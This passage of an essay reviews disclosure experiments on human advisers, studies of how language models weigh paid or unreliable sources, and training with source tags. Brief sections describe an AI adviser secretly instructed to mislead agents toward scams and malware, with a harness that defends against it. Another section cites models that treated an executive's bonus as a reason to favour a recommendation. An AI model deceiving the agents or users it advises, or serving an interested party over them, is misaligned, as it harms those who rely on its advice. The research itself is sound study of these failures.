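| In front of the adviser, who knew about a mystery prize | 55% | 82% |
| In private | 12% | 42% |
| In front of the adviser, then revised in private | 21% | 41% |

In the last row, 71% of the choosers who received a disclosure picked the worse game while the adviser was watching. Many changed their minds once the adviser left.

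Some choosers may have picked the worse game out of generosity, but the evidence counts against that as the main explanation. By my arithmetic from the face value of the prizes, picking game B in the first experiment cost the chooser about $2.50 on average and gave the adviser a roll worth up to $5. Yet choosers were less pleased with their choice after disclosure. In another experiment, every chooser learned about the conflict, either from the adviser or from a note the researchers had written on the chooser's instructions. Three quarters picked the worse game when they learned of the conflict from the adviser, compared with 53% when they learned of it from the note.

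A further experiment varied whether the adviser knew about the researchers' note. When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 77% of choosers picked the worse game. When the note disclosed it instead, 60% picked that game if the adviser knew about the note, and 43% if the adviser didn't. The 43% is about the same as the 42% who picked it in the first experiment with no disclosure. Removing most of the social pressure seems to have removed the harm from disclosure, but the warning still didn't help choosers avoid the worse game.

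Some receivers may instead comply because refusing would suggest they thought the adviser dishonest. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports this concern in four experiments, three of which used medical scenarios. For example, a patient may find it awkward to turn down an operation just after the surgeon has mentioned being paid for it. Someone reading a company's web page alone has little reason to feel either kind of pressure.

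### Why advisers exaggerate

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggest two reasons why disclosure makes advice worse. One is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser who expects the listener to discount the advice exaggerates to compensate, as the seller in Dean's example does. The other is moral licensing, in which the adviser feels less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. An honest adviser who feels bound by professional duty might resist strategic exaggeration but still succumb to moral licensing.

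The jar and house experiments can't distinguish between these motives, because either would lead advisers to inflate their suggestions more when the conflict was disclosed. In the jar experiment, conflicted advisers' suggestions exceeded their private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when it was disclosed. In the house experiment, the gap grew from $31,351 to $51,562 with disclosure.

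The dice games offer some evidence for moral licensing. An adviser whose chooser picked game B could then choose either game in private, so advisers had nothing to gain strategically from the choice. Of those whose conflict had been hidden, 33% took game A, the better one, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisers with a hidden conflict took the worse game to persuade themselves that their advice had been fair, while those who had disclosed the conflict felt no need to. The same pattern appeared in their second experiment, but it was weaker and not statistically significant.

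Disclosure also didn't significantly increase the share of advisers who recommended the worse game. Most recommended it even without disclosure, which left little room for an increase. Advisers choosing between two games also can't adjust how much they exaggerate, as advisers who name a price can.

### When advisers can refuse the conflict

In all these experiments, the advisers had to accept the researchers' incentive, but many real advisers can refuse one. A doctor can decline a drug company's gifts, and a reviewer can turn down free products. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested whether disclosure encourages advisers to refuse such incentives.

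They first ran a version without a choice. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 of them were filled in. Receivers saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they estimated the number of filled dots to within ten. Advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Disclosing this incentive backfired, as it had with the jars, raising the average advice from 29 dots too many to 92 and the average estimate from 14 too many to 100. Receivers said they trusted the advice less after disclosure, yet their estimates were on average slightly higher than the advice.

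The researchers then let advisers choose between being paid $5 if the receiver was accurate and $10 if the receiver guessed at least 100 dots too high. One experiment used people from Pittsburgh as advisers, and another used 248 university alumni. Some of the alumni could also decide whether to disclose their choice.

| Advisers and rule | Accepted the conflict | Average advice, dots too high | Receivers who were accurate | Receivers' earnings |
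|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, no disclosure | 63% | 62 | 14% | $0.71 |
| Pittsburgh, compulsory disclosure | 33% | 8 | 35% | $1.73 |
| Alumni, no disclosure | 39% | 57 | 30% | $1.49 |
| Alumni, compulsory disclosure | 16% | 23 | 51% | $2.53 |
| Alumni, voluntary disclosure | 24% | 32 | 52% | $2.59 |

This is the best evidence in favour of disclosure. Disclosure cut the share of advisers who accepted a conflict of interest by roughly half or more, and the people they advised earned more without having to work out how much to discount the advice. Most of the advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons. In the Pittsburgh experiment they also earned less than those who accepted, so they weren't simply picking the more profitable option.

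Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, but the conditions favoured it. Receivers learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, and advisers knew that receivers would learn this. All 65 advisers who had refused the conflict of interest said so, and 11 of the 20 who had accepted it disclosed it. This result is close to Milgrom's argument that buyers should treat silence as bad news, which works only if buyers notice the silence. Sah and Loewenstein point out that people often fail to notice it. For example, films released without a screening for critics earn more than films that get bad reviews.

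In the Pittsburgh experiment, advisers who had chosen the conflict of interest didn't give significantly more biased advice when they had to disclose it. Sah and Loewenstein think that people can't easily feel licensed by a warning about a situation they chose for themselves. A strategic adviser would have had just as much reason to exaggerate after choosing the conflict, so this result favours moral licensing as the explanation for the earlier experiments. But only 48 advisers accepted the conflict, and they were probably less scrupulous than average.

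### Replication and reputation

In 2019 Sah published a direct replication of the main study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose a conflict of interest. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made receivers give higher estimates, discount the advice more or become less accurate, and thought the original study hadn't shown this either. The effect on advisers has therefore held up better than the effect on receivers, though other experiments by Sah have found that advisers in some settings give less biased advice after disclosure.

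The coin-jar advisers also had no future business to lose. Deck and Tracy (2021), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, tested advisers who did. In each round, a client chose one of two advisers, read that adviser's estimates for two jars, picked a jar and kept its value. Clients then rated the adviser from one to five stars, and other clients could see the average. Advisers earned 75 cents whenever a client chose them and another 50 cents if the client picked jar A. An extra star over the rival raised an adviser's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points.

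When the conflict was hidden, advisers showed no bias. They valued the same jar 11 cents lower when it carried the bonus than when it didn't, a difference consistent with chance. When clients knew about the bonus, advisers valued the same jar 52 cents higher if it carried the bonus. Clients could hardly detect a bias that small, and their ratings barely changed. Given the same pair of estimates, clients who knew about the bonus were also about 10 percentage points more likely to pick the jar that paid the adviser, perhaps because some wanted to help.

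Deck and Tracy's experiment had only 72 participants, and in their most cautious analysis the 52-cent bias was only marginally significant. But earlier studies, according to Sah and colleagues, found that disclosure can reduce bias when the same two people deal with each other repeatedly and reputation matters (Koch and Schmidt, 2010), or when receivers can punish bad advice (Church and Kuang, 2009). Reputation does seem to restrain advisers, but it is unsettled whether disclosure strengthens or weakens that restraint.

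### Second opinions and honest advisers

Robertson used the online version of the coin-jar task to compare disclosure with other remedies, with all participants acting as receivers. The advice came from the 2005 averages, so biased advisers' advice was automatically more inflated when their conflict was disclosed. The experiment therefore can't confirm that disclosure corrupts advisers, but it does test how receivers respond to the resulting advice.

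| Advice received | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | $9.76 |
| One biased adviser, conflict hidden | $4.85 |
| One biased adviser, conflict disclosed | $6.49 |
| One honest adviser, no mention of pay | $4.71 |
| One honest adviser, with a note that the adviser's pay depended on accuracy | $3.56 |
| One honest adviser, with a warning about a conflict | $4.77 |
| One biased and one honest adviser, no mention of pay | $3.97 |
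| One biased and one honest adviser, both disclosed | $2.75 |

A second opinion from an honest adviser more than halved the error of people whose first adviser had disclosed a conflict. Disclosure increased the error by $1.64 when people had only the biased adviser, but reduced it by $1.22 when they also had the honest one, even though the biased adviser's suggestion was more inflated. Disclosure helped in the second case because it let people identify which adviser to follow.

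Robertson also tested good advice from a conflicted adviser. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, criticize earlier research for often confusing the effect of disclosure with the effect of bad advice, and this test separates them. Errors were $1.21 larger with the warning than with the note about accuracy, but only six cents larger than when people were told nothing about pay. Robertson concludes from the first comparison that a warning can drive people away from good advice. The better reading is that the note about accuracy helped and the warning did almost no harm. In this experiment, people seem to have trusted an adviser with unknown incentives as little as one with a declared conflict.

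Even inflated advice from someone with a disclosed conflict was much better than no advice, so banning conflicted advice would help only if honest advisers replaced the conflicted ones.

Robertson would rather remove the conflict at its source. One way is to pay advisers for results, so they gain when the client does. Another is blinding, in which an expert gives an opinion without knowing which side is paying for it. Robertson developed this idea for court cases, where each side can otherwise hire the witness who suits it. The results for honest advisers suggest how much such schemes could achieve if they worked, but the experiment didn't test blinding. It also gave participants second opinions for free, without their having to ask. Robertson concludes that people are bad at judging when they need unbiased advice, so many might not pay for it.

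### When disclosure helps, does nothing or harms

Disclosure helps most when it leads advisers to give up their conflicts of interest or receivers to find a better adviser. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed on whether it leads advisers to give up their conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein report that after the District of Columbia made drug companies disclose their marketing costs, the companies' spending, including gifts to doctors, tended to fall between 2007 and 2010. But Deck and Tracy cite research on a later federal law that found average payments to doctors hardly changed, while fewer doctors received larger sums.

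Disclosure should also help when the adviser knows little more than the receiver, because the receiver then loses little by ignoring the advice. Robertson suggests this may be true of stockbrokers who pick shares. That is an extrapolation from the coin-jar experiment, in which the advisers knew far more than the people they advised.

Disclosing a conflict of interest sometimes has little effect on how people respond to advice. Robertson describes a trial by Silverman and colleagues in which doctors read summaries of research on a new drug. Learning about the researchers' conflicts of interest had no significant effect on how likely the doctors were to prescribe it. Deck and Tracy cite a 2019 study by Rose and colleagues in which patients became more aware of their doctors' links to industry, but kept their appointments and trusted their doctors as much as before. In both cases, the people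 receiving the advice had no obvious way to tell how much the conflict had affected it.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is most likely to do harm when advisers can't avoid the conflict, know about the disclosure before they give the advice, and are free to exaggerate. Harm is also likely when receivers have to answer an adviser face to face. A source tag on training text differs from these disclosures partly because somebody adds it after the text is finished, so the writer can't exaggerate in response to it.

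Even when a warning about a conflict of interest does no harm, it helps only people who know how much to discount the advice. Cain expects institutional investors and experienced lawyers to know this because they deal with conflicted advisers repeatedly, but doesn't expect most patients or home buyers to. Most home buyers never find out what the houses they turned down sold for, so they can't check whether the agent's price advice was too high.

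## Experiments in which models are told who is speaking

Most people in the disclosure experiments didn't know how much to discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest. A language model might do better, since its training text includes a great deal about salespeople and commissions. Researchers test this by putting a claim and its source into the prompt and measuring how much the model's answer changes. In simple scenarios, several models take a speaker's payment into account much as people do. They do so far less consistently with real advertisements, and even when models judge a source to be weak, their answers often don't reflect that judgement.

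Of the experiments below on how much a model trusts a source, only those by Wu and colleagues vary what the speaker stands to gain, which is money. The others vary the source's authority, accuracy or intentions. A model needs to take these into account to discount an interested source, but a model that does so won't necessarily discount one.

### Paid advice in simple scenarios

Wu and colleagues ran a more basic experiment before using Oktar and colleagues' vigilance model as their standard for rational discounting. Two copies of either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a counting game with pictures of coloured circles. The second player saw a harder version of each picture, made a guess, and then saw a number from the first player. Sometimes the number was advice, which the prompt warned might not be honest. At other times the second player "spied" the first player's real answer, which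 should carry more weight because it was not chosen to mislead.

Both models moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice, and further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it. People do the same, but when the models reasoned step by step they moved much further than people, covering over 60% of the distance to the other player's number in three of four cases. People covered 34% for advice and 37% for spied answers. The models may have moved further because they had more to gain from a second opinion, rather than because they were gullible. Their first guesses were right only 16% to 43% of the time, against 55% for people.

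The second experiment used four speakers, ranging from strangers to people close to the listener, and varied the speaker's payment across four levels. In scenarios about finance, property and medicine, a speaker recommended an option, and the language model rated how good it was. The language model separately rated how much it trusted each speaker and how attractive each payment was. Wu and colleagues put those two ratings into the vigilance model to calculate how much each recommendation should have influenced the language model, given its own view of the speaker's motives.

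| Model | Type | Correlation with the rational calculation | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Large | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Large | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Large | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | Reasoning | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small | 0.61 | 0.70 |
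| Llama 3.2 3B | Small | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Small | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The large models without special training in reasoning came closest to people. The reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, did worse, especially when helping a user decide whether to accept someone else's recommendation. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the rational calculation was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself and −0.14 when it advised a user, which is the more usual task for a chatbot.

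A high correlation means that a model discounts some speakers more than others in the right pattern, but the discounts may still be too small. A model that made every discount a tenth of the proper size could score close to 1. The design also made the task easier, because each model rated all 16 combinations of speaker and payment in one conversation, where nothing else changed. Someone reading the web rarely sees the same recommendation from a person paid $10 and a person paid $1,000.

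### Sponsored videos

For the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the product names so that the models couldn't rely on brand information from their training. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each transcript with the video's title and the channel's description. In separate conversations, the models rated the product's quality, how much the sponsorship deal benefited the channel, and how much viewers could trust the channel.

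If a model discounted rationally, its rating of the product should have followed from the other two ratings. Across 12 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation with the rational calculation was weak at best, ranging from −0.01 to 0.19.

Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". This raised the correlation significantly in 8 of the 12 combinations. The average rose from 0.06 to 0.18 and the highest value was 0.31, still far below the large models' results in the simple scenarios. Prompts about bias in general helped less. Even with the extra sentence, the models usually did better on short transcripts than on long ones. For example, when GPT-4o gave its own rating without reasoning first, its correlation was 0.39 for the shortest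 quarter of the segments and about zero for the longest quarter. The other material in a long advertisement seems to distract models from the fact that someone paid for it.

These low correlations don't show that the models believed the advertisements. Every channel had been paid, so a model could have heavily discounted all 300 promotions and still produced a correlation near zero if the remaining differences between its ratings were mostly noise. The researchers had no independent measure of product quality to check this against.

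A model can also notice a financial interest and treat it as a reason to agree. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes models that knew a chief executive's bonus depended on a profit target. They could openly cite the bonus as a business reason for a recommendation, when they should have set it aside. This concerns whom a model serves more than whom it believes, but it suggests that an incentive tag would need to present the incentive as a reason for caution.

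### Authority against repetition

In theory, a second copy of a press release should not strengthen a reader's belief in what it says. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested in *Whose Facts Win?* whether models follow that rule when told who is speaking. They gave 13 open models (3 to 72 billion parameters) two tables of facts about an invented person, building or product. The tables disagreed on one entry, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much this changed the probability of each answer. They presented every pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

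All the models preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

Trusting a civil registry about a date of birth is reasonable, but the same trust in government sources would be harmful where the government is an interested party, as in the Chinese state media that Waight and colleagues traced. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can be captured and lobbied, and don't recommend that models adopt this ranking.

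The ranking also broke down easily. The researchers set a government agency's table against a social media claim and strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 |

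Either form of repetition was enough to make the models prefer social media to the government. A rational reader would give some weight to a second user, who might have checked the fact independently, and none to a second copy from the same user. But a second table from the same user swayed the models almost as much as one from a different user, and adding a second name to a single table had little effect. A press release that a search finds on three websites could benefit from repetition in the same way, even if the model can see that all three copies came from the company.

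Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning, which they tried on one small model, Gemma 3 4B. A frozen copy of the model answered each question without repetition, and they trained a second copy to give the same answer probabilities when one of the tables appeared twice.

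With this training and a prompt about credibility, the effect of repeating an unsourced claim that contradicted a government agency's fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. The effect of repeating a social media user's claim fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training examples had used only newspapers and private individuals, so what the model learned carried over to new kinds of source. A drawback was that the model's preference for a government agency's claim over an unsourced one fell from 29.6 points to 21.5 when nothing was repeated.

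This is the most promising result on repetition, but the copies were exact, and the researchers point out that deleting duplicates would also have worked in such a simple setting. The experiment didn't test cases where several sellers make the same claim in different words.

### Advisers declared to be wrong

A reader who knows how often a source is right can better judge how much to discount its claims. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave models this information and found that they largely ignored it. The experiments used small models of two to four billion parameters. The researchers added a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)" to four-option multiple-choice questions and ran each question hundreds of times to see how the odds of that answer changed.

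The change in odds is comparable to the likelihood ratio in Bayes' theorem. On average, a professor's suggestion multiplied the odds of an answer by about 47 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 31 in Gemma 4 E2B. A dog's suggestion multiplied them by about 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma. In one chain of thought, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

In a further test, the prompt described an independent predictor, stated how often it was right, and said that it otherwise chose at random among the three wrong options. If the stated accuracy is *r*, the predictor's suggestion should multiply the odds of the suggested option by 3*r* / (1 − *r*). A predictor that is right 25% of the time is guessing, so its suggestion should leave the odds unchanged, while a suggestion from one that is never right should reduce them to zero. The table shows Guo and colleagues' average results converted into multipliers.

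| Stated accuracy | Correct multiplier | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 18.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 57 | 54 | 6.8 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 82 | 8.2 |

Both models became more likely to choose an answer after a predictor that was never right suggested it. Qwen responded somewhat to the predictor's stated accuracy, while Gemma hardly did. Qwen's multiplier at a stated accuracy of 95% happened to be nearly correct.

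The models could move away from an answer when the prompt rejected it directly. "A professor thinks the answer is not (X)" divided the odds of that answer by about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. When a predictor that is always wrong suggests X, the answer is also not X, but the model has to infer this from the predictor's record. The models failed to make that inference, which is also needed to discount an interested source.

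Blunter warnings reduced the effect of suggestions but did not eliminate it. A suggestion attributed to "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still multiplied the odds by about 1.5 on average. Guo and colleagues also placed suggestions inside a passage that looked like a retrieved web page, with a warning that the passage was untrusted and that the model should not rely on its answer. These suggestions multiplied the odds by 3 to 8, depending on the model and the supposed speaker, which was less than without the warning.

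Some of this may be obedience more than trust. In a few chains of thought, the models treated the malicious actor's suggestion as an instruction from the user. Guo and colleagues suspect that post-training is partly responsible, because it can reward a model for following a prompt's suggestions. To show that this could happen, they built a tiny model and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a useless one, and it began to follow the useless one too. They had no access to the training of the real models and couldn't afford to repeat the experiment on large ones, so this remains a possible explanation.

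### Judging a source and acting on the judgement

Larger models don't clearly do better when the sources are real. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. Each model first estimated a number, such as the percentage of Americans who thought of God as a judge in 1973. The researchers then told it what figure a particular news outlet had given and asked it to estimate again. They used 132 real outlets, with reliability scores that combined several existing ratings.

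A model that weighed sources well would change its answer more for a reliable outlet than for an unreliable one. The models did so in 51% or 52% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. An outlet's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Newer and larger models were better at recognising when a figure was closer to the truth, but no better at using the source.

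Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked the models to rate each outlet's reliability before revising their answers, which made it possible to distinguish misjudging an outlet from failing to act on the judgement. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the established scores, and the size of their revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, so they were only moderately good at either task. Rating the outlet first still helped, and Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend it as an easy addition to systems that search the web.

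The near-chance result probably makes the models look worse than they are. A model that can already answer correctly has no reason to change its answer for any outlet, and GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when it was given a wrong figure. An outlet's general reliability may also be a poor guide to whether it has copied a survey figure correctly. Reliable outlets can also have a stake in what they report, as when a newspaper is accurate on most subjects but partial about its owner's business.

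This result seems to conflict with the firm ranking of sources that Schuster and colleagues found. The main difference is probably that their models received two conflicting sources together and had no relevant knowledge of their own, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' models received one outlet at a time. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, tested both arrangements. They wrote documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites and labelled each with a web address. The prompts told models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

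When the answer appeared only in an untrustworthy document, such as a piece of fan fiction, the models should have said they didn't know. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 instead repeated the document's answer at least 99% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best but still repeated it in 37% to 71% of cases. When a reliable document contradicted the untrustworthy one, o3 gave the wrong answer less than 10% of the time in all but one pairing of sources. GPT-4o's error rate ranged from 10% to 34%. When asked directly, all the models could identify which sources were better.

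Reasoning models generally did best in the SMeL Test but did worse than the large models in Wu and colleagues' second experiment. In the SMeL Test, a model can note that a document is fan fiction and discard it, whereas a paid recommendation should be given less weight, but not dismissed, and how much less depends on the payment and the speaker.

A rival source in the prompt therefore helps, though it isn't always enough. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that six models reliably detected fabricated statistics when examining a source alone, but accepted them when combining several conflicting sources. Sometimes a model noted the fabrication in its reasoning and endorsed the source anyway.

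A visible track record may work better than a label. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) includes a test in which six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 20 weeks of river forecasts by two villagers in an invented valley. One villager had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. On new forecasts, every model put more confidence in the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Five of the six extended some of this trust to the forecaster's natural explanations of other local events, but hardly any to explanations that involved spirits. These models were much larger than those Guo and colleagues tested, so it isn't clear whether the record or model size made the difference. None of these experiments tried the equivalent for commercial text, which would be to show models a seller's past claims and how they turned out.

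### Bad advice to current agents

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested the most recent models in any of these experiments. Six 2026 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were given 24 tasks as agents. They had to find a safe download among websites that carried viruses, choose the best deal among listings that included a scam, or pick the one code change that repaired a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, advised them. It had the right answer and secret instructions either to help or to mislead.

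Without advice, the agents succeeded in about 71% of cases on average. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and misleading advice lowered it by 41 points. The drop from misleading advice varied widely. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 75 points when it navigated websites but by only 10 when it chose between code changes. The figures for single models are rough because there were only 4 website tasks and 10 code tasks, but the average drop is too large to be due to chance.

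The agents could tell good advice from bad when asked. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the consequences of following misleading advice at −0.47 on average and those of following helpful advice at 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trusted the adviser too readily and didn't use their ability to judge the advice. The models in the SMeL Test failed in a similar way.

Two remedies reduced the damage. Telling the agent that the advice might be manipulative, and to follow it only if it seemed correct, recovered 18 of the 41 points but had almost no effect on the coding tasks. A more elaborate "vigilance harness", which splits the decision into separate queries, recovered 36 points. One query extracts the action that the adviser recommends, another rates where that action would lead without access to the adviser's argument, and a third chooses an action without any advice.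 The harness then follows the adviser only if a formula's estimate of the adviser's helpfulness exceeds its estimate of the agent's own ability.

The harness mostly achieves this by ignoring the adviser. It starts by estimating the adviser's helpfulness at 0.5. A single piece of good advice, rated 0.54, raises the estimate to about 0.57, which is still below the ability of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time alone. So agents with the harness lost 17 of the 20 points that helpful advice had gained them, and agents given the simple warning lost 16. An agent with the harness does roughly as well as one with no adviser, which is good when advisers are often hostile but bad when an interested source is also knowledgeable, as manufacturers often are.

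The agents also didn't know what their adviser wanted and had to infer it from the advice, as a reader does with an unsigned page. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a current model would take into account a clear statement that its adviser earns a commission.

### From the prompt to the training text

A future model could pass all these tests, discounting every paid recommendation in its prompt by the right amount, and still have absorbed the same sellers' framing during training. This is possible because the prompt contains both the claim and its source when the model forms its answer, while pretraining only rewards the model for predicting the text of a sales page and never requires it to judge how much the page should change its later answers.

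Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that language models generally learn from documents without metadata, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by style. A model also can't discount a seller's claim if it can't distinguish that claim from its other background knowledge.

Most of these experiments also deliberately excluded background knowledge. Wu and colleagues removed brand names from the advertisements, while Schuster and colleagues and Ahdritz and Kleiman invented the things their documents described. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the source in the prompt, but it also removed the background knowledge that inherited framing would affect.

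A model that correctly discounts interested sources in its prompt might even preserve a slant it already has. In the invented example of 1,000 documents about a test, a model that copied its training text gave a favourable answer 75% of the time, while the independent writers alone would have led to 40%. Suppose these figures are two models' starting beliefs that the test is good, and each model then reads one more favourable page from a seller, which warrants a likelihood ratio of 1.19. The first model should move from 75% to 78%, and the second from 40% to 44%. Both have discounted the new page perfectly, but they still disagree as much as before because this doesn't correct what the first model learned from earlier pages.

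Still, the ability to discount a paid speaker's claims in a prompt shows that some models have learned how payment affects what people say. Researchers can separately test whether a model can apply this knowledge during training by attaching source tags to its training documents.

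## Training experiments with source tags

Some developers already attach source tags, such as web addresses, to training documents. An incentive tag would also record what the writer or payer stands to gain. No published experiment appears to have tested incentive tags, though one may exist under another name, such as funding labels. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that tagged training documents with web addresses, random strings or notices that a document is fiction. None of them involved a source with a commercial or political stake, so applying their results to sellers and governments is an inference. The experiments suggest that tags can help a model distinguish between kinds of writer, but that a written warning does little during training unless other training text makes the warning useful.

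### What an incentive tag would contain

An incentive tag needs at least an author, a payer and the direction of the stake. It should also say whether the writer would still gain if the claim were false, because a seller who must refund unhappy customers deserves more trust than one who keeps the money. Two invented documents about the "egg timer" test might carry these tags:

| Field | Seller's web page | Publicly funded study |
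|---|---|---|
| Author | Company that sells the test | University researchers |
| Payer | The same company | National research council |
| Direction of the stake | Gains if readers think the test is useful | None known |
| Gains even if the claim is false | Yes | No |

Whether a claim favors the company making it matters, because a company's criticism of its own product is stronger evidence than its praise. A company's stake also varies between claims on the same page. Tagging each claim would capture these differences, but it would take much more work than tagging each page.

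Even tagging whole pages takes a lot of computing if a language model has to write the tags. Princeton researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model write a two- or three-word topic for every document in a training set, which took about 1,500 hours of graphics processor time, roughly as much as pretraining their own 1.6-billion-parameter model. Tagging by web address takes almost no computing, but only 12.2% of the pages that matched Chinese state wording came from known government or news sites. A tag based on the printed author list would have credited the ghostwritten glyphosate review to three outside scientists.

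A developer can put the source tag before the document and train the model to predict only the document, so that it learns what sort of text follows each tag. Or the developer can put the tag at the end and train the model to predict it too, so that it learns to infer from the text who stands to gain.

The developer must also decide which tag to put on a user's question. In the invented case of 1,000 documents, a model that reproduces the text that goes with each tag would give a favourable answer 90% of the time to a question tagged "seller" and 40% of the time to one tagged "no known stake", as in the independent writers' documents. A question with no tag would probably still get a favourable answer 75% of the time, the rate across both groups of documents. The developer could add "no known stake" to every question without the user seeing it.

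That would make the model imitate independent writers, which is different from giving each source's evidence the right weight. To weigh evidence this way, a model would have to learn less from some documents than from others during training. The experiments with web addresses are mainly relevant to the choice of tag at question time, and those with random strings to how much the model learns from a document.

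### How tagging differs from disclosure

An incentive tag resembles the disclosures that often failed in experiments on people, but only some of those failures have a counterpart in training.

| Failure in people | Counterpart in a model's training |
|---|---|
| Advisers exaggerate more once they have disclosed | None for existing text, which the writer has already finished |
| Receivers feel pressure to help or not to offend the adviser | None, because no adviser is present |
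| Receivers don't know how much to discount | Yes, because the tag names the stake but not how often such writers are wrong |
| A number influences people even after a warning | Apparently yes, since models absorb claims from documents marked as fiction |
| Readers take a disclosure as a sign of expertise | Possible, if the tagged documents are detailed and agree with one another |

The first row could change if companies learned that developers tag their pages, because they would then have a reason to publish through people whose pages carry a better tag. Monsanto appears to have published through other people in much the same way long before anyone trained a chatbot.

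Tagging also lacks the greatest benefit of disclosure, which can persuade advisers to give up their conflicts of interest. The other remedy that worked was a second opinion from an honest adviser, and the nearest equivalent for a language model would be a set of trusted answers in the training text.

### Training with web addresses

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues at Princeton (2025) tested whether a document's source could help a model learn faster. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put each page's website address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text and trained the model to predict only the text. They removed the addresses for the last 10% because people normally ask questions without one. They call the method MeCo, for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

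A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. With ordinary training, the same model averaged 55.7% after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. A model that skipped the final phase and saw addresses until the end scored only 50.3% on questions without them. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, but they found gains at four model sizes and with three training sets.

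Putting a web address before a question also changed the trained model's answers. On a test of common sense with no worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site. With Wikipedia's address, the text it generated was several times less toxic than an ordinary model's. Even invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com worked. Across all ten tests, though, addresses chosen to suit the task raised scores by an average of only half a point.

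So the model still associated addresses with kinds of text after a final training phase that left the addresses out. This is encouraging for a "no known stake" tag on users' questions. But a model can write less like 4chan when given Wikipedia's address and still have absorbed the claims in its 4chan training text. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether the model gave less weight to a claim that appeared only on a low-quality site.

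Replacing each address with a random string left the average score at 56.7%. The gain therefore seems to come from learning which documents belong together, and the model doesn't need to know what the label means. Keeping only the ending of each address, such as "org", lost about half of the gain, so the groups also had to be fairly small. An incentive tag such as "seller" might likewise begin as only a name for a group of documents, without conveying any warning. But meaning must play some part when a developer uses tags to steer answers, since an invented address can only work through the words in it.

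Developers now use such tags to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 196-billion-parameter model whose training documents carried readable tags for content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was trained to predict the tags as well as the text. After that, the tags served only as context. The fields the report lists don't include who paid for a document or what the writer stood to gain.

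### When tags help and when they harm

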